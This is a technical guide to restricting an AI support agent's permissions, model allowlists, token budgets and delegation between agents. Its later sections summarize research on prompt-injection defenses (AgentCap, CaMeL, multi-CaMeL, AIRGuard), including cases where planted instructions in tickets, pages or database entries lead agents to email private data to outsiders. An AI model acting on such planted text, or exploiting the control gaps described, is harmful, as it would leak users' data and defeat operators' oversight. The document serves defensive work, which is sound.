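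Training permissions matter only where the provider still accepts training jobs. OpenAI closed fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, to organizations that had never used it. On July 2 it also excluded those that had not called a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on January 6, 2027, it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models, which it will do on January 14, 2027, for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

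At Microsoft, the availability of fine-tuning depends on the model. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on the company's Foundry blog, announces extended training for those two models, but only for current customers. According to the software company Tessl, Google and Amazon still offered managed fine-tuning to enterprise customers after OpenAI's announcement. Both providers' permission lists also include fine-tuning. Tessl's brief remark does not mention new customers, so they should confirm that fine-tuning is available for the particular model.

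### Training rights in a default key

If a developer creates an OpenAI key so that an agent can classify tickets, and keeps the default setting, "All", the key has full permissions, according to OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions*. The developer can instead choose "Read Only" or "Restricted", which lets them set permissions one by one.

The key cannot exceed its owner's rights in the project. If K is the set of permissions on the key, and R₁, R₂ and so on are the owner's project roles, the key allows

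K ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …).

When K is "All" and the owner is an ordinary project member, the key has every permission in the member role, including model requests and write access to files and fine-tuning. A ticket sorter with this key can therefore upload a dataset and train a model on it, even though nobody decided that it should be able to.

Under the formula, giving the owner an additional role that allows only invocation does not reduce access, because permissions from all roles are combined. The operator has to restrict the key or remove the member role, and then wait before testing, since role changes can take up to 30 minutes to apply.

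The names of OpenAI's roles are a poor guide to their permissions. A project viewer can see fine-tuning jobs but can't start them or send model requests, while an organization reader can do both. Agents often run under a service account, which belongs to an application instead of a person. OpenAI's key-creation dialog shows no permission controls for service account keys, so an operator should test what such a key can do.

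Most OpenAI customers now cannot use the right to train models. An organization that has never fine-tuned a model cannot start a fine-tuning job, whatever its keys allow, and from January 6, 2027, no self-serve customer can. Excess rights matter more where training is still available. For instance, Google's Editor role would let a ticket-sorting agent replace the model it runs on.

An earlier edition of Google Cloud's *Vertex AI access control with IAM* warns that predefined roles often contain more permissions than the customer needs. It suggests a custom role with only the endpoints.predict permission, granted to a service account on one endpoint. This role would suit the support agent well.

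A role can also gain permissions after someone grants it. The administrator role in the earlier guide allows everything that matches `aiplatform.*`. The newer guide lists a permission that the earlier one doesn't, for validating the reward in reinforcement tuning. Anyone with the wildcard would have gained that permission without an edit to their role. The company should therefore date its inventory and repeat it when a provider changes its list of permissions.

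### Two meanings of "read" and "write"

AWS gives every action an access level, such as "List", "Read" or "Write". In Bedrock, InvokeModel is "Read", while fine-tuning and importing a model are "Write". In Mantle, sending a request to a model, starting a fine-tuning job and importing custom weights are all "Write".

Either label is defensible. A call resembles reading because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. But Mantle also has actions for retrieving and deleting a past inference request, which suggests that each request is a stored object that the caller creates.

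AWS policies grant actions by name, and the label only describes them. This causes problems when a person or a script chooses actions by label. Suppose the company gives its agents all "Read" actions in both services so that they can view resources without changing them. The agents can then call any model in Bedrock but none in Mantle.

Somebody notices the failures in Mantle and grants the agents all "Write" actions there. This lets the agents call models, but also fine-tune them, import weights, delete customized models and change how the whole account retains data.

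The labels are inconsistent even within Bedrock, where a batch job is labelled "Write" although it does the same thing as calling InvokeModel repeatedly. Patterns in the action names are no more reliable. In Bedrock, `Invoke*` does not match batch jobs, whose action is CreateModelInvocationJob. In Mantle, `Create*` matches inference, fine-tuning and importing. OpenAI avoids part of the problem by using a third label, "Request", for calls to its main model endpoints.

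The remedy is to classify each action by what it does to a model and leave the provider's label out of the decision.

### The support agent's completed inventory

Suppose the company runs both of its models on Bedrock. After an early experiment, a developer left the agent's cloud identity with `bedrock:*`, which allows every Bedrock action on every resource. An environment variable still holds a prototype's OpenAI key, which was created with the default permissions. The agent also has a shell for opening attachments and a ticket-search tool that uses its own model to summarize results.

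| Act | Model | Route | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoke | Small model | InvokeModel | Allow |
| Invoke | Large model | InvokeModel | Allow |
| Invoke | Every other model on Bedrock | InvokeModel | Close |
| Invoke | Any model on Bedrock, in bulk | Batch job | Close, since tickets arrive one at a time |
| Invoke | Whatever a router, agent or flow uses | Prompt routers, InvokeAgent, InvokeFlow | Close |
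| Invoke | The search tool's model | Ticket-search tool, with its own key | Allow, with the model fixed in the tool's settings |
| Invoke | Any OpenAI model open to the company | Old key in an environment variable | Revoke the key |
| Create | Small model | Customization job | Give to a separate training identity; the agent may only propose a job |
| Create | Small model | Folder of labelled tickets | Remove write access |
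| Create | Any open-weight model | Shell with internet access but no GPU | Remove the shell and open attachments another way |
| Import | Any | Import jobs and marketplace endpoints | Close |
| Promote | Any custom model | Deployment actions in Bedrock | Give to the person who approves new versions |
| Promote | Small model | Configuration line behind the name "ticket-sorter" | Already closed, because the agent cannot edit the file |

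The agent's daily work needs three of these 13 routes. Before closing the other ten, the company should check its logs for signs that the agent uses them. The check should cover at least a month, because a shorter period could miss the monthly fine-tuning proposal.

The inventory has to combine permissions with facts about the provider. The OpenAI key, for example, has permission to fine-tune, but it cannot start a fine-tuning job because this company has never fine-tuned a model at OpenAI. It can still upload files and run up a bill on any model the company can use.

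The first three rows all depend on InvokeModel. Removing that action would block the third, but the agent needs it to sort tickets, so the company has to specify which models the action covers.

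## Limiting which models an agent may call

The support agent's list of permitted models has two entries. Security practitioners call this an allowlist, because the agent may call only the models on it. The company could put the list in any of six places, each of which covers only some of the agent's calls.

| Where the limit sits | What it can stop | What goes around it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Some attempts, if the model complies | Text hidden in a ticket, or a mistake by the model |
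| Runtime setting | Model calls that the runtime itself makes | A script or another program on the same machine that has a key |
| Gateway | Every call sent through it, from any program | A direct call to the provider with another key |
| Provider project | Every call made with that project's keys | A key from another project or provider |
| Cloud account policy | Calls by the account's identities, for the actions it covers | An action the policy leaves out, or another provider |
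| Network endpoint | Calls that leave by that connection | Any other way out, and calls that a provider makes on its own servers |

The last two rows are easy to confuse because AWS uses the same policy language for both. A service control policy (SCP) sets the maximum permissions for the accounts in an organization, and it applies to their identities wherever they call from. An endpoint policy applies only to traffic on a particular private network connection to Bedrock. According to AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock*, only the endpoint policy applies if the caller's identity belongs to an outside account.

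Both kinds of policy can specify individual models, which an ordinary firewall rule usually can't do because it filters only by the server's address, and many models share one address.

### Lists inside the runtime

Spin is an open-source framework for web applications made of small components. Spin's *Serverless AI API* states that a component has no access to any model by default. The developer grants access by adding a line such as `ai_models = ["llama2-chat"]` to the manifest, a file that declares what each component may use. The component passes Spin a model name and a prompt, and Spin runs the model, so the component doesn't need a key that could leak.

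This setting covers only the models that Spin runs. A component with internet access and a provider's key could still call a hosted model through an ordinary web request. In a sample manifest, Fermyon (2023), the company behind Spin, blocked such requests by including an empty list of permitted web hosts alongside the model list.

Docker Compose, a tool for running several containers together, has a similar default. Docker's *Models* explains that a service can use a model only if its own entry in the configuration grants access. But containers usually have internet access, so an operator would again have to restrict the network separately.

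Coding agents need longer rules because they choose models in many ways. Anthropic's *Model configuration* describes `availableModels`, a list of allowed models for Claude Code that administrators can deploy and users cannot extend. The list applies to the main session, subagents, skills and fallback models. Claude Code also has a `deniedModels` setting, which blocks a model under every spelling of its name. The rules for subagent calls cannot do this because they match literal text.

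However, the list doesn't cover the "Default" option unless the administrator also turns on `enforceAvailableModels`. Without that setting, an administrator might permit only Sonnet and Haiku, two families of Claude models, but on most accounts a user who selects "Default" would still get Opus 5.5.

An entry for `claude-opus-5` also permits Opus 5.5, because that model's name starts with `claude-opus-5`. Administrators can require exact matches, but versions of Claude Code before 2.1.283 ignore both that setting and `deniedModels`, so Anthropic advises administrators to also set a minimum version.

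In one case, Claude Code doesn't check the list. If the list excludes the usual model for auto mode's classifier, and the session uses a Fable model through a provider other than Anthropic, the classifier can run on Opus 5 even if the list doesn't allow it.

Model restrictions also depend on the settings reaching the user's machine. Anthropic notes that model controls in its admin settings don't apply to sessions on Bedrock, Google's platform or Microsoft Foundry, so administrators have to deploy a settings file for those sessions. Claude Code may also skip fetching the organization's settings if a user has set a custom server address, according to Anthropic's guide to server-managed settings.

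Checks on the provider's server don't depend on the user's software. An outdated copy of Claude Code may still show a model that an Enterprise customer has disabled, but Anthropic rejects any request to use it. However, this restriction applies only when a member signs in or uses their own key, not when an agent uses credentials that belong to the organization, such as a service key, as an unattended agent is likely to do.

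### Gateways and provider projects

A gateway is a server between agents and model providers. It holds the providers' keys and gives each agent a key that works only at the gateway. An agent that also has a provider's key can call the provider directly, so the inventory of credentials has to come first.

*AI Gateway Model Allowlist* documents a gateway from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. When a team owner turns on the allowlist, every model then available stays enabled until the owner removes it. Models that Vercel adds later start out disabled. A request for a disabled model returns error 403.

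Vercel's list doesn't cover private models that the team registered. Owners can create keys that bypass all of the team's restrictions. Vercel recommends giving these keys an expiration date, and the inventory should include them. The feature costs $0.10 per 1,000 billed requests, or $63 a month for the support agent's 630,000 calls.

Other platforms allow access by default. Databricks' *Discover and govern access to model services* explains that all account users can query the models Databricks supplies until an administrator removes the default grant. A new grant on the whole group of models also covers any that Databricks adds later.

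OpenAI lets a customer restrict which models each project can use. According to OpenAI's *Admin APIs*, the `allow_list` mode permits only the listed models, while `deny_list` blocks them and leaves the project's other models available. Either list can include the customer's own fine-tuned models. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, an allow list is the better choice for an agent with a fixed job because it blocks any model the customer hasn't listed. It would also have limited what someone could do with the forgotten OpenAI key in the support agent's environment.

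### Working through a Bedrock allowlist

Bedrock customers used to have to enable each model before anyone could call it. AWS has removed that step, so a new model is open to every identity whose policies don't exclude it. AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* gives a starting policy. It allows every Bedrock action on every resource, but denies `InvokeModel` and its streaming version on everything outside a `NotResource` list of Amazon's Nova models and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

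AWS refuses a call unless some statement allows it, and a matching Deny overrides any Allow. If *A* is the set of denied actions and *L* the `NotResource` list, the Deny applies to action *a* on resource *r* whenever

*a* ∈ *A* and *r* ∉ *L*.

Some calls involve several resources, and a Deny on any of them stops the call.

Suppose the support agent's large model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its small model is a Nova model that the company has fine-tuned and deployed. The table shows how the first draft handles seven calls.

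| Call | What AWS checks | First draft | What the company wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, directly | InvokeModel on the model | Allows | Allow |
| Unapproved model, directly | InvokeModel on the model | Refuses | Refuse |
| Unapproved model, through the Converse interface | InvokeModel on the model | Refuses | Refuse |
| Large model, through an inference profile | InvokeModel on the profile and the model | **Refuses** | Allow |
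| Fine-tuned small model | InvokeModel on its deployment | **Refuses** | Allow |
| Batch job on an unapproved model | CreateModelInvocationJob on the model and the job | **Allows**, if the agent may pass a role to Bedrock | Refuse |
| Unapproved model, through Mantle | CreateInference on a project | Refuses, **unless another policy allows it** | Always refuse |

An inference profile is a named route to a model, often across several AWS Regions. AWS's *Prerequisites for inference profiles* states that a policy naming a profile must also name the model in each Region the profile uses. The first draft lists the model but not the profile, so its Deny blocks calls made through the profile. Braintrust, which makes tools for testing AI applications, says calls to Nova models go through profiles rather than directly to the model. A policy that approves every Nova model but lists no profiles could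 therefore block Nova entirely.

The fine-tuned small model fails for a similar reason. AWS treats a custom model's deployment as a separate kind of resource, and the wildcard for Nova covers only Amazon's own models. The agent could not sort any tickets under this policy.

Batch jobs use an action that the Deny doesn't list, so it doesn't block them. Starting one also requires `iam:PassRole`, a non-Bedrock permission to pass a role to another service. An agent that happens to lack this permission can't start the job, but the policy doesn't ensure that.

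A company can fix this by adding the batch action to the Deny, as AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon Bedrock* does when it blocks a single model. If the Deny uses a `NotResource` list, a company that wants to run batch jobs on approved models also has to add the jobs to that list. A batch job needs rights on both the model and the job, as the sample policy in AWS's *Required permissions for batch inference* shows, so the Deny would otherwise block it even when the model is approved.

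Mantle's actions begin with `bedrock-mantle:`, so neither statement in the first draft covers them. The agent cannot use Mantle until somebody attaches a policy such as AWS's *AmazonBedrockMantleInferenceAccess*, which allows `CreateInference` on every project with any model. Adding `CreateInference` to the Deny statement would block all calls through Mantle, because the action applies to a project and the list contains no projects. To permit only certain models, the policy has to use AWS's `bedrock-mantle:Model` condition for this action.

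AWS's post also contains a shorter policy that denies every Bedrock action outside a list of Nova models. This policy closes the batch gap but blocks much more, including inference profiles and the content filters that AWS calls guardrails. It still doesn't cover Mantle.

The support agent needs neither batch jobs nor Mantle, so its corrected policy can be simple.

| Effect | Actions | Resources |
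|---|---|---|
| Allow | InvokeModel | The small model's deployment, the large model's inference profile, and the large model in each Region the profile uses |
| Allow | GetInferenceProfile | The large model's inference profile |
| Deny | InvokeModel and its streaming version | Everything except the resources in the first row |
| Deny | CreateModelInvocationJob and Mantle's CreateInference | Everything |

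The policy includes GetInferenceProfile because AWS requires it for calls through a profile. The policy allows three of the seven test calls (the two to the large model and the one to the small model) and refuses the other four. The Deny statements matter if somebody later attaches a broader policy to the same role. Until then, everything else is already refused because the narrow Allow statements don't cover it.

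The company could put the Deny statements in an SCP instead, but an account-wide SCP has to permit every model that any application in the account uses, while a policy on the agent's own role can limit the agent to two models.

A related mistake is to deny direct calls to foundation models, the ready-made models on Bedrock, to force everyone to use profiles. AWS re:Post's *Enforce Amazon Bedrock Usage Through Tagged Application Inference Profiles Using SCPs* points out that this breaks the profiles too, because they call the same models internally. Its corrected policy checks which profile a call came through. The article also warns that the lists of actions need updating whenever Bedrock adds a new way to call models.

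Even a correct policy works only if AWS enforces it. That enforcement had a gap in 2025–26, which is a reason to test the policy with real calls. The two Deny statements also don't cover calls that pass through another agent.

### Why a name does not fix a model

All of these lists identify models by name. If the model behind a name changes, the list permits the new one without anyone having approved it.

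In Claude Code, the alias `opus` means Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own service but Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic also moves aliases to newer versions. If a user's setting is `haiku`, a session saved on Haiku 4.5 resumes on Haiku 5.5 after the alias moves.

Even specifying a full version name doesn't guarantee that the named model will answer. When safety classifiers flag a request to Opus 5.5, Claude Code can rerun it on Opus 5 if the topic is biology, or on Opus 4.8 if it is cybersecurity. It checks the replacement against the allowlist first. An operator who needs to know which model answered should log both the model requested and the model that responded.

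Approving a router by name causes the same problem, unless something also checks the model it picks. Vercel has "virtual models", names that stand for other models, and checks the underlying model against the allowlist.

The corrected Bedrock policy has this weakness too. It names the small model's deployment, and the UpdateCustomModelDeployment action can put a different custom model behind an existing deployment. The company therefore doesn't have to change the policy every time it promotes a new version, but anyone with permission to use that action can promote a model. Spin has a similar weakness because it finds each model by its folder name, so anyone who can write to that folder can replace the model.

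An outsider can take over a model's name on Hugging Face, a public hub that identifies models by author and model name. *Model Namespace Reuse*, a 2025 report by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes how this attack works. After an author deletes an account, anyone can register the same account name. An attacker can then upload a different model under the old author and model name, and any program that loads the model by name will fetch the attacker's version.

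The attack can also work when an owner moves an account to a new name, according to SecurityWeek, and the malicious model can run the attacker's code on the victim's machine. An allowlist of names would not stop this, because the malicious model uses an approved name.

One common defense is to pin a version by requesting a particular release, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, instead of an alias. This prevents unplanned upgrades, but the customer still relies on whoever controls the name to keep using it for the same model.

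Pinning a model file's hash lets the runtime check the model without relying on the author's name. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and with a standard method such as SHA-256, changing a single weight produces a different value. If an attacker re-registers the author's name and uploads another model, its hash won't match the pinned one, and the runtime can refuse to load it.

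An operator can hash a model only if it has the model's files, so this works for an open model on the company's own server but not for a hosted one like Claude. The hash should cover every file that affects the model's behavior, including any adapter, the configuration and the tokenizer (which converts text into the numbers a model reads). The runtime should check the hash each time it loads the model, because somebody could alter the files after the download.

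A matching hash shows that the files haven't changed, not that the model is safe. If the model already had a backdoor when the operator recorded the hash, it will pass the check every time. The operator should therefore record the hash of the exact files it tested.

### The support agent's token budget

An allowlist doesn't limit how often an agent calls a permitted model. The support agent sends 1,000 tickets a day to the large model. If each call uses 3,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), that makes 3 million tokens a day. A daily cap of 4.5 million tokens allows for days 50% busier than usual.

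Suppose a bug makes the agent call the large model 10 times a second. If the cap is *C* and the agent has already used *u* tokens that day, the budget stops the loop after

*t* = (*C* − *u*) / (calls per second × tokens per call).

A loop that uses 30,000 tokens per second would reach a daily cap of 4.5 million tokens in 150 seconds, or 1,500 calls, if no tokens had been used that day. At the end of a normal day, with 3 million tokens already used, it would reach the cap in 50 seconds. With no cap or rate limit, the loop could run for eight hours overnight and use 864 million tokens, equal to 288 normal days of use.

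An alert can't replace a spending cap, because someone has to read it and act on it. OpenAI's spend alerts, for example, notify the team when a project's spending reaches a threshold. Consent prompts don't limit an unattended agent's spending either. Claude Code can ask before it bills a Fable model to paid usage credits in an interactive session, but it bills without asking in non-interactive mode.

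The token counter has to cover every call and be out of the agent's reach, so a gateway is a good place for it. The gateway should reserve a call's maximum possible tokens before sending it and return the unused part afterwards. If it subtracts tokens only when a call finishes, and each call takes 20 seconds, the loop will have 200 calls in progress when the budget runs out. Those calls would take usage 600,000 tokens, or 13%, over the cap.

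When the cap stops the loop, it also stops legitimate work. If the loop starts just after midnight, the large model will answer no tickets for the rest of the day. A rate limit gives people time to react. At 10 calls a minute, which is about 14 times the agent's average rate, the loop would take 150 minutes to reach the cap instead of 150 seconds.

Budgets cannot prevent harm that takes only a few calls. A single call can send a confidential ticket to the wrong company. Misuse that stays below the cap can also continue indefinitely. The 1.5 million spare tokens allow 500 extra calls on a normal day, or 15,000 in a 30-day month. Comparing the number of large-model calls with the number of escalated tickets would reveal these extra calls, but a cap on all large-model calls together would not.

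Tokens are also an imperfect measure of cost. If the company later approves a model that costs five times as much per token, the same cap permits five times the spending. The cap also covers only the calls that the gateway counts. These don't include the ticket-search tool's model calls, which use the tool's own key, so that tool needs a separate budget.

### What tight lists cost

A list that permits only one exact version of a model will cause an outage when the provider retires that version, because the list blocks its successor. The support agent could not answer 1,000 of its 20,000 daily tickets without the large model, and could not answer any without the small one.

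Claude Code warns users when the model they request has a retirement date, but not when its output is in JSON, which other programs often read. An unattended agent may therefore give no warning before its model is retired.

If no entry on a Claude Code allowlist matches an available model, `enforceAvailableModels` stops restricting the Default option, and the only warning appears in debug mode. A list whose only model has been retired could leave users on a model that nobody approved. Anthropic advises keeping at least one entry that is certain to be available. `deniedModels` is stricter. If no permitted model remains, a session that would start on the Default option fails to start.

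Sometimes blocking a model causes no failure. If a subagent asks for a forbidden model, Claude Code runs it on a permitted one instead. In interactive sessions it warns the user about the change, but not for members of an agent team. The work continues, perhaps at lower quality, and the operator may not connect any drop with the restriction.

Long lists of exact versions can also exceed size limits. According to AWS re:Post, an SCP can have at most 5,120 characters. The full entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5 takes about 80, so one policy has room for around 60 models, or fewer if it also lists their inference profiles. A wildcard such as `amazon.nova-*` saves space and avoids some outages when models are retired, but it also allows every future model whose name matches, before anyone at the company has tested it.

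The support agent uses so few models that it doesn't need a wildcard. The company can list the current large model and one successor it has already tested, then switch before the retirement date, while it can still go back to the old model.

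## Limiting what an agent gains by calling other models and agents

Suppose the company adds a research agent that looks up unfamiliar products. It can search the web, open pages and email suppliers, and the support agent can send it questions. The Bedrock policy still permits only two models, but a customer's ticket can now lead to a web request or an email.

### Calling a model and calling an agent

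A bare model (one without tools) only returns text. Calling it gives the support agent more computation and sends a copy of the ticket to the model's host. The answer may be wrong or contain a planted instruction, but the support agent can act on it only with the permissions it already has.

When one agent calls another, the called agent may use its own tools before it answers. For example, a support agent that has no permission to send email can still get email sent by calling a research agent that does.

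It isn't always obvious whether a callee is a model or an agent. A hosted model that can run web searches on the provider's server is closer to an agent, and so is a summarizing tool that follows links. For every callee, the inventory needs to list the tools that can run before it answers.

### An upper bound on authority

Let P(x) be the permissions that x holds, and let c₁, c₂ and so on be everything that x can call. The upper bound on the authority of x is

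U(x) = P(x) ∪ U(c₁) ∪ U(c₂) ∪ …

The bound for each callee also covers whatever that callee can call, so the calculation follows every chain of calls to its end. If two agents can call each other, the calculation counts each one once. U(x) therefore combines the permissions of everything x can reach.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) pools tools in the same way in its formal model of agents that call other agents. In one example, a coordinating agent has no tools of its own but can call one agent that reads a database and another that sends email. An audit of the coordinator's own tools would find nothing, but the bound includes both the database tool and the email tool.

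The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every callee does whatever the caller asks. It can still be too low if the list of callees is incomplete. The list should include programs that act on files the agent writes, such as a scheduled retraining job, and other companies' agents. If nobody can find out which tools one of those agents has, the bound is unknown.

The support agent has four permissions: reading tickets, searching old tickets, calling the small model and calling the large one. The research agent has three: searching the web, opening any page and sending email. (It also runs on a model of its own, whose host sees the text it receives.)

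| Arrangement | Rights the research agent can use | Bound for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| No research agent | None | 4 permissions |
| The research agent uses its own rights | Search the web, open any page, send email | 7 permissions |
| It uses only rights that the support agent passes on | None | 4 permissions |
| The same, after the company lets the support agent open pages on two suppliers' help sites | Open pages on those two sites | 5 permissions |

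The three added permissions are riskier than they would be alone because they can be combined with the original four. Adding the research agent makes it possible for the first time to both read tickets and write to strangers, so an instruction planted in one ticket could get other customers' tickets emailed to an outsider.

If the support agent passes on a set of rights D, the research agent works with P(research) ∩ D. The support agent can only pass on rights it has, so D lies within P(support) and the call does not raise the bound. In the third arrangement, the call also leaves the research agent with no rights to work with, because the two agents have none in common. The company has to give the support agent a narrow web permission before that agent can delegate one.

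This calculation is valid only if the research agent's runtime sets its own credentials aside. If it keeps its email key and the request only specifies which rights to use, the bound is still seven. Even the narrow permission can leak a little ticket text, because a page request can include it in the web address, where the two suppliers could read it.

Silverlock applies a similar limit to whole tasks. When a task starts, the system restricts it to the permissions shared by an approved template, whoever started the task and the agent service. No later step can exceed that limit, whichever agent carries it out.

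### Passing on rights with tokens

To delegate safely, the support agent needs a credential whose permissions the research agent can't expand. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues one for each proposed tool call. For a product lookup, it works as follows.

1. The support agent proposes to open a help page and declares a purpose from a fixed list.
2. A policy engine outside the model checks seven conditions. The agent must not be in quarantine, the tool must be in the catalog, sensitive arguments must have an acceptable source, the policy must permit the declared purpose, the agent's trust score must be high enough, any prerequisite steps must be complete, and the new right must not form a forbidden combination with others in the session.
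3. If all seven hold, the engine signs a token that names the agent, session, action, resource and purpose. It also sets an expiry time and a maximum number of calls.
4. The support agent signs a child token for the research agent.
5. A gateway checks every signature from the child back to the engine's original token, along with expiry, revocation and the remaining budget, and only then forwards the call.

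If *a* is the action, *r* the resource, *b* the call budget, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further handovers allowed, a child token must satisfy

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*.

Suppose the support agent's token allows five page requests within 60 seconds and one handover. The support agent can give the research agent three requests and 30 seconds. The research agent can't pass the token on, because that would take *d* below zero. It also can't turn a right to open pages into a right to send email.

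The rule has two limitations. A parent can't narrow a token's resource, so a token for the whole web always covers the whole web, and the engine has to issue narrow tokens from the start. The rule also compares each child only with its parent. Four children with five requests each would satisfy it and could make 20 requests in total, unless the gateway also deducts their calls from the parent's budget.

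Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public benchmarks in which planted text tries to redirect an agent. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones in banking, travel, Slack and office work. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases, and they added 51 clean ones. In the table, each arrow goes from the unprotected agent's result to the same agent's result with AgentCap.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks | User's task completed under attack | Loss on clean tasks |
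|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | 5.9 points |

Some of the remaining attacks only required the model to write something, which a check on tool calls can't stop. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, or a value from a field that nobody had labeled as untrusted. Each check takes under 0.2 milliseconds.

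The zeros need some caution because each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers wrote the AgentDojo policies with the list of user tasks in front of them. Knowing the tasks in advance is realistic for an agent with a fixed job like ticket sorting, but not for an open-ended assistant. The attacks also came from the benchmarks and did not adapt to the defense. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed attacks often make defenses look much better than they are. One filter that blocked every fixed attack let 28% through once the attacker could adjust the wording, although some designs that restrict the agent's actions remained effective.

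There is much less evidence on delegation itself. The only tests were nine attempts, in scenarios the researchers built, to enlarge a delegated right or reuse it in another session. AgentCap rejected all nine.

The trust score could also block legitimate work. It starts at 0.8, each denied or abnormal call multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal call closes 1% of the gap to 1. Three bad calls in a row bring it to 0.274, below the 0.3 at which the system quarantines the agent. Three malicious tickets in a row could therefore stop all ticket sorting if each one caused a denied call. The sample banking policy requires a score of 0.8 to send money, so under the default settings a single bad call blocks payments until the agent has made about 79 normal calls.

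### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A token limits what the research agent can do but doesn't check the reason, so it is still valid if text in a ticket leads the support agent to request a page for a bad reason. AgentCap's check on the source of arguments covers part of this problem. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, goes further by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions.

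CaMeL divides the work between two models. The planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program that sets out every step. A restricted interpreter runs the program and stores the tools' output in variables that the planning model never reads. When a step requires understanding that output, such as summarizing a ticket, the interpreter sends it to a second model that has no tools. The interpreter also tracks where each value came from and can check a security policy before each tool call.

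For the support agent, the program might read a ticket, have the second model assign it one of 30 categories, and save the result. An instruction hidden in the ticket could lead to the wrong category, but it couldn't add an email step, because the program has none. It could still influence which existing branch runs and corrupt values such as a recipient's address. The security policies are meant to catch corrupted values.

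This suits ticket sorting, where the steps are the same every time, but it suits the research agent less well, because that agent's next step often depends on the page it has just read. CaMeL is also significantly slower than defenses that only adjust prompts or filter text, according to *ToolFence* (2026), which used the same model in both roles.

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that the protection can fail when one CaMeL agent calls another. They built a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running on GPT-5.2 and protected by CaMeL without extra security policies. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One database entry contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

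The database agent and the coordinator followed their original plans. The coordinator then included the summary, with the instruction still in it, in its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the outsider. This happened even though each agent had kept text it treated as untrusted out of its planner. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

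They also prove that in any system of two or more agents where at least one tool returns untrusted data, protecting each agent separately doesn't guarantee that the whole system follows a plan based only on trusted input. The proof assumes, among other things, that a caller can ask an agent to use any of its tools and return the result.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into two channels, one for the trusted instruction, which the receiving agent's planner reads, and one for untrusted values, which the planner can't see. For example, a support agent could send "find the manual for this product" as the instruction and the customer's description of the product as an untrusted value.

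On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two figures are so close that the benchmark gives little reason to adopt the new protocol. The applicant attack is a better reason, because it shows what someone who targets the boundary can do. Multi-CaMeL also reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, though only modestly for the strongest of the five models tested.

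### Tracing who authorized an action

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent read untrusted text but doesn't accept it as a reason to act. Suppose the research agent opens a web page that tells it to send the customer's details to an "audit address". AIRGuard, which sits between the agent and its tools, handles the proposed email in four steps.

1. It converts the call into a standard form that records the kind of action, the target, the expected effect and the source that most directly prompted it. Here that source is the web page.
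2. It looks for authority that covers the action and the target. Only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can supply that authority, so the web page doesn't count.
3. For sensitive actions, it estimates the risk. A high estimate can lead to stricter treatment, but a low one can't authorize an action that nobody approved.
4. It chooses one of seven responses, from allowing the action to blocking it. In between, it can ask the user or run the action in isolation.

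Qin and colleagues tested this on AgentTrap, which has 91 attacks and 50 harmless tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack success rate fell from 36.3% to 5.5%, and the completion rate on harmless tasks fell from 88% to 84%.

AIRGuard reduced the agent's usefulness more on DTAP-150, a set of 100 malicious and 50 harmless tasks in fields such as finance and law. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it cut the number of successful attacks from 18 to 6, but the agent completed 38 harmless tasks instead of 47. With Sonnet, it stopped six more attacks, and the agent again completed nine fewer harmless tasks. If nearly all of an agent's tasks were harmless, unlike in this test, losing nine in 50 would not be worth it unless a successful attack did serious damage.

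The detailed case records suggest where some of the loss comes from. In one case, the attack tried to get the agent to publish a misleading ranking of suppliers, and AIRGuard stopped it by refusing to let the agent read the supplier list. That counts as a success, but the same refusal would also stop an honest comparison of suppliers.

Enforcing AIRGuard's rules in code stopped more attacks than only putting them in the prompt. On DTAP-150 with GPT-5.4-mini, the prompt alone reduced successful attacks from 22% to 17% without lowering the completion rate for harmless tasks. Enforcement in code reduced successful attacks to 4%, but the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 86% to 75%. On AgentTrap, attacks that got past the full system most often did so because it failed to recognize the decisive step as risky.

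### When a tool server asks for a model

Calls can also go from a tool back to the application that runs the agent, called the host. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, allows this through a feature called sampling. A tool server, which is a separate program that offers tools to the agent, can request that the host run a model for it. The server then needs no model key of its own, and the host's account is charged for the tokens.

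In the authority bound, this adds the host's model to the things the tool server can call. The server supplies the messages and may suggest a system prompt and a model, but the host makes the final choice. An operator with an allowlist should therefore apply it to sampling requests too. The server can also supply tools for the model to use, but it runs them itself, so a host that follows the specification gives the server access to the model's computation but not to the agent's own tools.

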